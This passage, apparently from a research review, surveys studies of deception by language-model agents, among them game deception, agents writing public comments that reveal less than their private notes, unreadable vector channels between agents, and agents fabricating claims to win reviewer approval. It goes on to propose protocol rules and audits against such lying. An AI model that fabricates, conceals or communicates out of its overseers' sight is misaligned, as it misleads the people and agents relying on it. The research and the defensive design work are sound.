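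The rules of the game may explain much of this difference. Impostors win by reducing the crew, so anything that accompanies a successful kill will tend to correlate with winning. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the acts may reflect good play rather than deception. The crew also won by voting out both impostors in only 7 of the 192 matches, so impostors seldom lost because they lied badly in meetings.

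Pretending to do tasks is a purer case of deception, since its only use is to look innocent. In a larger comparison of 1,152 matches, the three most successful impostor models that Ahn and colleagues examined faked tasks 12.6 times a game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. But this compares only six models, and in the 192 earlier matches, faking tasks had almost no relation to winning.

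Models with similar win rates also deceived in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash won 71% of its games as impostor and most often deceived by imitating ordinary crew behaviour, while Kimi K2.5 won 67% and most often deceived by making false statements. Restricting what agents may say would therefore probably hinder Kimi more than Gemini. The results also depend on the written account of everyone's location that agents received in addition to images. In ten trial games where impostors had only their own view, they killed nobody.

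### Public comments and private notes

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) compared what agents told their rivals with what they wrote for themselves. Three agents traded an asset that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each agent had private information, and their combined information was enough to determine the answer. In each round, agents could post comments that all the traders could read and write private notes to themselves for later rounds.

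Galanis compared the length and meaning of agents' public comments and notes. An AI judge also scored how much of an agent's private information its public comment revealed. Galanis counted comments that revealed less as more deceptive, so the measure includes withholding as well as lying. In 99% of markets, the public comments were on average shorter than the notes, and they differed markedly in meaning.

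The difference in length is weak evidence of concealment by itself, because an agent may want to record its calculations and plans in a note. A change between two groups of markets is more informative. After 1,772 markets, Galanis ran another 1,728 in which agents learned what had affected accuracy and profits in the first group. The gap in length and the measure of deception both increased. The extra information may have given agents more to write about in their notes, but that would not explain why their comments revealed less.

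Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which markets of different lengths ended. Galanis concludes that the models were matching a familiar pattern rather than planning ahead. Planning could explain openness at the end of a market, because information is worth nothing to a trader after its last trade. But agents also became more open in rounds 3 and 6 of markets that were certain to run for nine rounds, and then more secretive again. Traders whose last turn came before the final round did not open up on that turn.

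Letting agents comment did not make prices more accurate. Theory predicts this for rational traders, because their trades should reveal the information anyway. In the hardest markets, however, the agents' trades did not fully reveal it. The median price there was no better than a coin toss, and comments did not make up for the missing information.

The private notes had no other reader, so they show what agents withheld but not whether agents deceive more in private conversations. *Trilemma* gives weak evidence that privacy can help honesty. Across its three levels of confidentiality instruction, only 12 of 420 agents revealed the harassment or a threat to resign over it. Nine of the 12 did so in a direct message, nearly always to the manager, rather than in the group channel that Bob could read. However, agents chose where to post, and the experiment did not vary who could read a message,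 so the channel may not have caused the difference.

### Messages that people cannot read

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. As it reads, it stores some of them in a working memory called the key–value cache, which it uses to produce each word. Normally one agent turns its internal state into words, and the next agent reads them to build its own. Agents can instead pass the vectors directly, often through a small trained network that converts them into a form the receiver can use.

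Sending vectors instead of text saves time and can preserve details that a written message would leave out. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports a method 8.5 times as fast as text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), vectors beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair when the receiver had not seen the sender's material. However, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which vectors matched text but never did better, and adds that deployed systems of communicating agents still use text.

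These channels can carry a lot of data. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested a system in which agents passed on about 279 megabytes of internal state per question, along with a short readable statement. That is as much data as about 90,000 pages of plain text, at about 3 kilobytes per page. Most of it is redundant, because an honest sender computes its vectors from a much smaller amount of text.

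The receiver also may not use the message it gets. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* also cites an audit showing that agents can appear to communicate while their vectors convey little. *Draft-KV* (2026) therefore examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which message it gets, much as Lowe and colleagues did with small networks. Its method also trains the vectors so that another system can reconstruct text from them. People can read this text, but it may omit some of what influences the receiver.

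Replacing text with vectors can change how a system behaves even if the models inside it stay the same. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained the connecting networks on harmless tasks only. They then scored how far each system complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 100:

| System | Text | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
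| Three agents in a chain | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

Although this result concerns compliance with harmful requests rather than deception, it is a reason to doubt that a model that is honest in text will stay honest when it communicates by vectors.

Brito and Baquero came closest to testing deception itself. They showed that an agent's readable statement can look plausible while the internal state sent with it misleads the receiver. However, they planted the misleading states themselves, so the models had neither learned nor chosen to deceive. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) mentions that vectors could bypass safety checks designed for language, but its experiments included no harmful instructions.

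None of these experiments let language models with conflicting interests learn what vectors to send. Researchers have trained smaller networks this way. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, the newcomer misled its teammates, but in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, receivers exploited some of the senders.

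## How could agent-to-agent protocols make deception harder?

Deployed agents mostly exchange text and structured data rather than vectors, and protocols define the formats. Programs can therefore check parts of a message before an agent acts on it. How much these checks hinder deception depends on what they prove.

Suppose a school's buying agent wants 100 refurbished laptops from a dealer's selling agent. The buying agent has to establish that the other agent belongs to the dealer (its identity), that the dealer lets it sell at the agreed price (its authority), and that its claims about the laptops are true. Proving one of these does not prove the others, so an agent with the dealer's authorisation can still lie about the batteries.

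### What current protocols verify

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects clients, which are applications built on language models, to servers that offer tools and data. A dealer could use it to let buying agents search its stock. In the July 2026 version, clients and servers report their own names. MCP's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify these names and that developers should not rely on them for security decisions.

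MCP also has an authorization framework that lets a server check whether a client has permission to make a request. It is recommended but optional for connections over the web. The July version made the framework stricter. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now tie its credentials to the service that issued them and never reuse them with another.

MCP also lets a client check the form of an answer. A server may publish a schema that lists the fields in its answer and the type of each. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the server to follow its schema and advises the client to check that it has. If the schema requires battery capacity to be a number, the check will reject "excellent" but accept 95, even if the true figure is 60.

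The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is closer to what the school and the dealer need. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an open standard for agents that come from different companies and cannot see each other's internal workings. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, address and skills. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists signatures among the card's optional fields.

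To sign a card, the publisher converts it to a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same string of characters, and signs that string with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change, as the Agentic AI Foundation demonstrates with a card that readers can alter. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for one agent-building framework, explains that someone who alters an unsigned card could send the client's requests to another machine or advertise skills the agent lacks. In that framework, developers must switch on signing and checking separately.

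A signed card doesn't show what its agent is allowed to do. Lin (2026) points out in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that operators still have to check credentials and decide which cards to trust. The signature also doesn't guarantee that the card's contents are true. A dealer can sign a card claiming that the dealer sells only tested laptops without ever testing any.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, deals with permission to pay. In its original design, the user signs a "mandate", a record of either what an agent may buy or a specific basket the user has approved. A mandate could prove that the school agreed to pay $28,000 for 100 laptops with good batteries, but not that the batteries are good. It would still keep the description on record in case of a later dispute.

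| Protocol | Identity | Authority | Truth of claims about the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Names, unverified | Optional check of permission to make a request | Form only |
| A2A | Optional signature on the Agent Card | Card can state which credentials a caller needs, and operators check them | None |
| AP2 | Signature on the mandate | Signed record of what the user approved | None |

### How far false claims can get

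*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents can achieve with false claims when their identity and role are not in doubt. In three of its five settings, a proposing agent sought a reviewing agent's approval for something with a documented defect: a product feature that broke privacy rules, flawed code, or a scientific report with undisclosed departures from its registered plan. The reviewer could read the relevant rules and the submission. Six models played the proposer and three played the reviewer, and each side could send up to four messages.

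In the baseline, the proposer had to present the submission neutrally and accept the decision. In the other conditions, it was told to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and only the deception instructions allowed it to make things up. Another model then compared the proposer's statements with the documents. For example, an invented order from the company's data protection officer would count as a false claim because the documents recorded no such order.

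| Proposer's instructions | Runs with a false claim | Submissions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Present neutrally | 3.5% | 8% |
| Persuade, without fabricating | 56.7% | 27% |
| Deceive | 77.5% | 40% |
| Coerce, without fabricating | 42.2% | 14% |

The ban on fabrication was not enough to keep proposers honest. More than half of the runs with persuasion instructions contained a false claim, and the rate ranged by model from 13% for GPT-5.4 to 81% for Grok 4.20. A dealer's promise that it has told its agent not to lie therefore gives a school little assurance.

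Persuasion still raised approvals by about 18 percentage points when Smith and colleagues excluded runs with false claims, so false claims do not explain the whole increase. Proposers with any of the three sets of instructions could also keep arguing after a rejection, while baseline runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

The effect of the deception instructions depended on both the reviewer and the kind of claim. The next table shows the published effects in percentage points of approval, averaged over the six proposers.

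| Reviewer | Privacy review | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | +30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +53 | +41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +60 | +23 |

In the privacy reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted deception, while the other two reviewers approved far more often, even though the documents contradicted many of the claims. In the code reviews, Claude also failed to resist. When proposers won approval for code without making a false claim, they usually relied partly on statements about how the company would run it, such as which traffic would reach it. The proposers had no way of knowing these things, and the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them, but reviewers repeated them as fact.

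This pattern suggests that a careful reader can catch contradicted claims but not uncheckable ones. The settings also differed in their instructions and tools, which may explain part of the pattern. None of the three models used extended reasoning when reviewing, though it might have helped. Because Smith and colleagues told the proposers to deceive, the results show what the models can do, not how often a selling agent would deceive unprompted.

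### Eight possible rules

Protocol designers could add rules that address the truth of claims or make lying less rewarding. Some of these rules have much stronger evidence behind them than others.

| Rule | Evidence that it reduces deception or helps the receiver |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields for checkable claims | One experiment with language models, which also gave the receiver extra information |
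| Evidence that the receiver can check | One comparison between language models, with a single pair of models |
| Declaring who holds relevant information | Eight language models, in one game |
| Required answers to direct questions | Five language models, which lied more but also disclosed more |
| Binding offers | Small neural networks and theory |
| Random audits with penalties | Theory only |
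| Lasting identities | Language models, with mixed results |
| Limits on messages | Theory for their length, indirect evidence from language models for their number |

The sale of laptops shows how these rules interact. Suppose the batch is worth at least $20,000 to the school. Three further facts would each add to its value, and each is true of half of all batches, independently of the others:

| Fact | Added value | Cost of checking before the sale |
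|---|---|---|
| Every battery holds at least 80% of its original charge | $4,000 | $100 |
| No laptop has had liquid damage | $3,000 | $600 |
| Previous users treated the laptops gently | $3,000 | No test exists |

The selling agent knows all three facts, and the buying agent pays what it expects the batch to be worth. In free text, the selling agent will describe every batch as excellent. A buying agent that believes the description pays $30,000 even for a batch worth $20,000. One that ignores the description pays $25,000 for every batch, so a dealer whose batch is worth $30,000 may sell elsewhere.

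### Fields and evidence

The claim about the batteries is the easiest to move out of free text. The protocol could require the dealer to answer "yes", "no" or "not tested" to the exact statement in the table. A field labelled "Good batteries" would be too vague, because the dealer could later say that 60% was good for a machine of that age. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4.1 as trader and risk manager, claims in fixed fields helped good proposals win approval, but the manager's rules practically required those claims.

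Fields can also exclude useful information. If 40 of the laptops have French keyboards and no field covers keyboards, a buying agent that reads only fields will miss that fact. The protocol could keep a free-text box but let a fact affect the price only after the dealer has entered it in a field. New kinds of fact would then take longer to negotiate.

The dealer could back its answer with a log from a battery tester. If an independent testing firm signs the log, the school can verify that the firm issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The log also has to list the laptops' serial numbers, or the dealer could attach a genuine log from a better batch. A program should compare the log with the dealer's answer and the serial numbers with the delivery. This should not be left to a language model, because in the privacy reviews, two of the three reviewers approved more submissions despite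 having the contradicting documents.

Attached evidence can reveal more than the buyer needs, as when a repair record names a laptop's previous owner. The testing firm could sign only the statement that all 100 batteries passed, but the school would then have to trust the firm without seeing its readings. If the dealer chooses and pays the firm, the firm has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies may have been.

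### Setting the audit rate

Instead of requiring a log for every batch, a marketplace could test some batches at random. Suppose the dealer deposits $12,000. If a test exposes a lie, the dealer forfeits the deposit and receives only the price for worn batteries. A lie then gains the dealer $4,000 if the batch isn't tested and loses $12,000 if it is, so lying loses money on average once the chance of a test exceeds 4,000 ÷ 16,000, or 25%. Testing 30% of batches would cost an average of $30 a batch.

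For liquid damage, the same deposit gives a threshold of 20%, but if an inspection finds only half of the damage, the threshold doubles to 40%. Auditing 45% of batches would cost $270 a batch, nine times as much as the battery tests, to deter a lie worth less. The marketplace could instead store the dealer's signed answer and check it only when a repair shop opens a laptop that has broken down. That would be cheaper, but damaged laptops that keep working would never be checked, and the school would have to wait for any refund.

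The marketplace should choose at random which batches to test, and only after the dealer has committed to its answers. If the buying agent chose, it would have an incentive to stop testing once dealers seemed honest, and a protocol can take that choice away from it. The case for random testing still rests on theory, because the GPT-4.1 experiment did not try it against a determined liar.

Audits can also punish honest dealers. If the tester wrongly fails 2% of good batches, an honest dealer with good batteries would lose both its deposit and the extra $4,000 in 0.6% of sales, an average loss of $96 a sale. Requiring a second failed test before any penalty would cut this to about $2 if the two tests' errors were independent, but the same faulty tester might repeat its mistake. It would also help to make the penalty smaller for a result of 79% than for one of 50%.

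These errors would be more serious if a language model did the auditing. When Smith and colleagues audited 104 transcripts, they found that 23% of the statements their scoring model had flagged as false claims were flagged by mistake. In some cases, the proposer had only relayed text that a tool had returned. They corrected for the main types of error, and a marketplace would have to do the same before it took anyone's deposit.

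Showing that an agent's statement was false does not prove that the agent lied. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked proposers whether they had said anything they believed was false. Among runs with a false claim under the persuasion instructions, about two-thirds of proposers did not acknowledge one. Some may have been concealing a lie, and others may have believed what they said. A marketplace could correct the price after any false statement but keep the dealer's deposit only when a record, such as the dealer's own earlier test, shows that the dealer knew the truth.

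### Blank fields and direct questions

Once the marketplace audits battery claims, a dealer with worn batteries can leave the field blank or enter "not tested". If the buying agent treats a missing answer as average, the dealer gets $2,000 more without making a false claim. Some language models in MixTalk made this mistake.

The protocol could instead treat a missing answer as "no". MCP has a similarly cautious default. Servers can label a tool with hints, such as whether it only reads data, and clients treat an unlabelled tool as able to do more than read (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the battery example, this default would do little harm to honest dealers, since those who have not tested their batteries can do so for $100.

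Treating "unknown" as an admission of damage is harsher when the question is about liquid damage. A dealer that bought the laptops from another firm may not know whether they have any, and finding out costs $600, so it would lose money for answering honestly. But if "unknown" is treated as average condition, a dealer that knows of damage will answer "unknown" to hide it.

The protocol could separate these dealers by also asking who refurbished the laptops. A dealer that opened them in its own workshop can hardly claim not to know about liquid damage. In *Four Bridges*, a similar announcement reduced deception overall but led to more outright denials, which nobody could check before the vote. In the laptop sale, workshop records could later contradict a denial. The declaration would push the dealer from omitting the damage towards falsely denying it, which is easier to punish. No experiment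 has tested this combination.

A declaration may also reveal private information, such as the dealer's suppliers or a customer's past purchases. The marketplace could hold these details and open them only if a dispute arose, as long as both sides trusted it to do so.

MCP already has a mechanism that could require an answer. If the selling agent submits its offer to a server that the school runs, the server can reply that it needs more input and list the missing fields. MCP's designers meant this for things like a missing username, but the school could use it to hold up a sale until the dealer answered a question about liquid damage. The dealer should have to choose between "yes", "no", "unknown" and "confidential", because a required text field would accept an evasive answer such as "all units have been carefully assessed".

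Questioning agents works best when their answers are also checked, because pressing agents for reasons in *Trilemma* produced both more disclosures and more lies. The school cannot tell the two apart without an audit or a later inspection.

### Claims that no test can settle

Once the batteries are audited and the refurbisher is recorded, the selling agent's best remaining opportunity to deceive is to claim that the laptops were gently used. It can write that "careful office staff" used them, whatever their history. The proposers in the code reviews did much the same when they described how the company would run the code.

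Fact-checking may not help even when every statement is checkable. In another of Smith and colleagues' settings, two research agents shared a forum, and one had secret instructions to draw the other away from its line of research without making anything up. It rarely made anything up, but with these instructions the share of runs in which the other agent switched direction rose by 21 percentage points. Smith and colleagues class this as persuasion, but the agent hid its aim by pretending to have a research interest, which a broader definition would count as deception. Likewise, a selling agent could truthfully mention the ten best laptops in every message and never mention the rest.

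The buying agent could ignore all claims of gentle use and pay every dealer a price that assumes average use. This removes the reason to lie, but it underpays dealers whose laptops were used gently.

A binding guarantee can convey some information that free text cannot. Suppose a gently used batch has 5 breakdowns in its first year and a roughly used one has 25. If the dealer offers to pay $150 for each breakdown and the school adds $3,000 to the price in return, the dealer gains $2,250 from the guarantee on a gently used batch but loses $750 on a roughly used one, so the offer is evidence that the batch was gently used.

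| Batch | Extra payment | Expected cost of the guarantee | Dealer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently used | $3,000 | $750 | $2,250 |
| Roughly used | $3,000 | $3,750 | −$750 |

Only dealers with gently used laptops gain by offering the guarantee, so buyers can infer gentle use from the offer. A flat fee for claiming gentle use would not let buyers tell these dealers from the others.

However, the guarantee gives the school a reason to deceive. The school can report breakdowns that never happened or blame the dealer for a laptop that a pupil dropped. The protocol would then need evidence from the school too, such as a signed report from a repair shop.

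An agent can also lie to get a binding offer accepted. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling task, two assistants had to agree on a meeting time, and each saw only its own user's calendar. The meeting was booked as soon as both selected the same slot. When both negotiated honestly, 97% of runs ended on a slot that suited both users reasonably well. When one could lie, it won its user's favourite slot in 70% of runs, up from 3%. Sharing the calendars would expose many of these lies, but also private appointments. A calendar service could instead confirm that a user was busy at 1 p.m. without revealing the appointment.

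### Penalties for an agent that is easy to replace

A dealer can delete a selling agent that has been caught lying and start another under a new name within minutes. Banning the agent therefore barely hurts the dealer, and if lying carries no other penalty, testing less than 100% of batches won't deter it. If the dealer would forfeit a deposit of only $1,000, the marketplace would have to test more than 80% of batches to deter a lie about batteries.

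A threat to the agent itself may have little effect either. Under the coercion instructions, proposers could file reports against the reviewer, and in one setting repeated reports triggered a formal review of the reviewer's role. These instructions raised approvals by only about 6 percentage points across the three review settings. When reviewers mentioned a threat in an approval message, they never gave it as a reason for approving. But reviewers had rules to apply, and this may have made them unusually firm. In the scheduling task, where the proposer could report the other agent for misconduct, Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini accepted the proposer's favourite slot in 73% to 79% of coercion runs.

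Making the dealer's company pay is safer, because the company can respond to a lost deposit by changing the model's instructions or using a different model. The loss alone doesn't change a model whose weights are fixed. Large deposits, however, can keep out small, honest dealers, who may not have $12,000 to tie up in every sale.

A lasting identity could replace part of the deposit. If a dealer expects to make ten more sales through the marketplace at a profit of $1,200 each, losing its place there would cost it $12,000, as much as the deposit. The identity has to be tied to the company rather than to whatever name the agent gives. MCP doesn't verify names, and since July it has treated each request independently of earlier ones, so the marketplace would have to keep its own record of past conduct.

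Reputation deters lying only while future sales matter. A dealer about to close can use a good record to sell one last bad batch, and a new dealer has no record to offer. The experiments with language models give limited support for relying on reputation. Memory of past conduct barely changed the overall rate of lying in the resource game, and a good record in *Avalon* could help a player that was now working against the group.

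Permanent identities also reduce the buyer's privacy. If the school uses the same identity everywhere, dealers can link its purchases and estimate how much it will pay, much as the seller in the fruit game inferred a buyer's tastes from its first choice. The marketplace could give sellers permanent identities and buyers a new name for each purchase, but then the school could more easily get away with false breakdown reports.

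### How long and how often agents may write

Limiting message length to prevent vague or manipulative text leaves the sender fewer possible messages, which in theory can help or harm the receiver, depending on what the sender gains. A tight limit also gives the dealer an innocent explanation for leaving out liquid damage. If a marketplace limits free text, it should exempt the required fields. It should also warn senders about the limit, which *Four Bridges* did not do.

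Deliberately adding noise to messages is even less suitable, because noise helps only when errors go unnoticed, and a digital signature reveals any change to the message it covers.

Limiting the number of attempts looks more promising. Smith and colleagues counted how many approvals had occurred by each of the reviewer's replies and compared them with the baseline:

| Proposer's instructions | First reply | Second | Third | Fourth |
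|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +1.5 | +9.3 | +15.2 | +19.1 |
| Deceive | +5.0 | +15.9 | +24.5 | +31.3 |
| Coerce | +0.7 | +3.2 | +4.8 | +5.8 |

Most of deception's effect on approval rates came after the first reply, when proposers could respond to objections and try again. This does not prove that a limit of one message would reduce the effect to 5 percentage points. A proposer that expected only one chance might use its most effective lies at once, and a reviewer that had to decide immediately might approve more often. Smith and colleagues did not test different limits in the review settings.

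Honest agents also need to send further messages, for instance to correct a misreading. The school could therefore allow unlimited haggling over the price but reconsider a rejected claim about quality only if the dealer submits new evidence, such as a test done after replacing worn batteries, rather than a better description of the same batteries.
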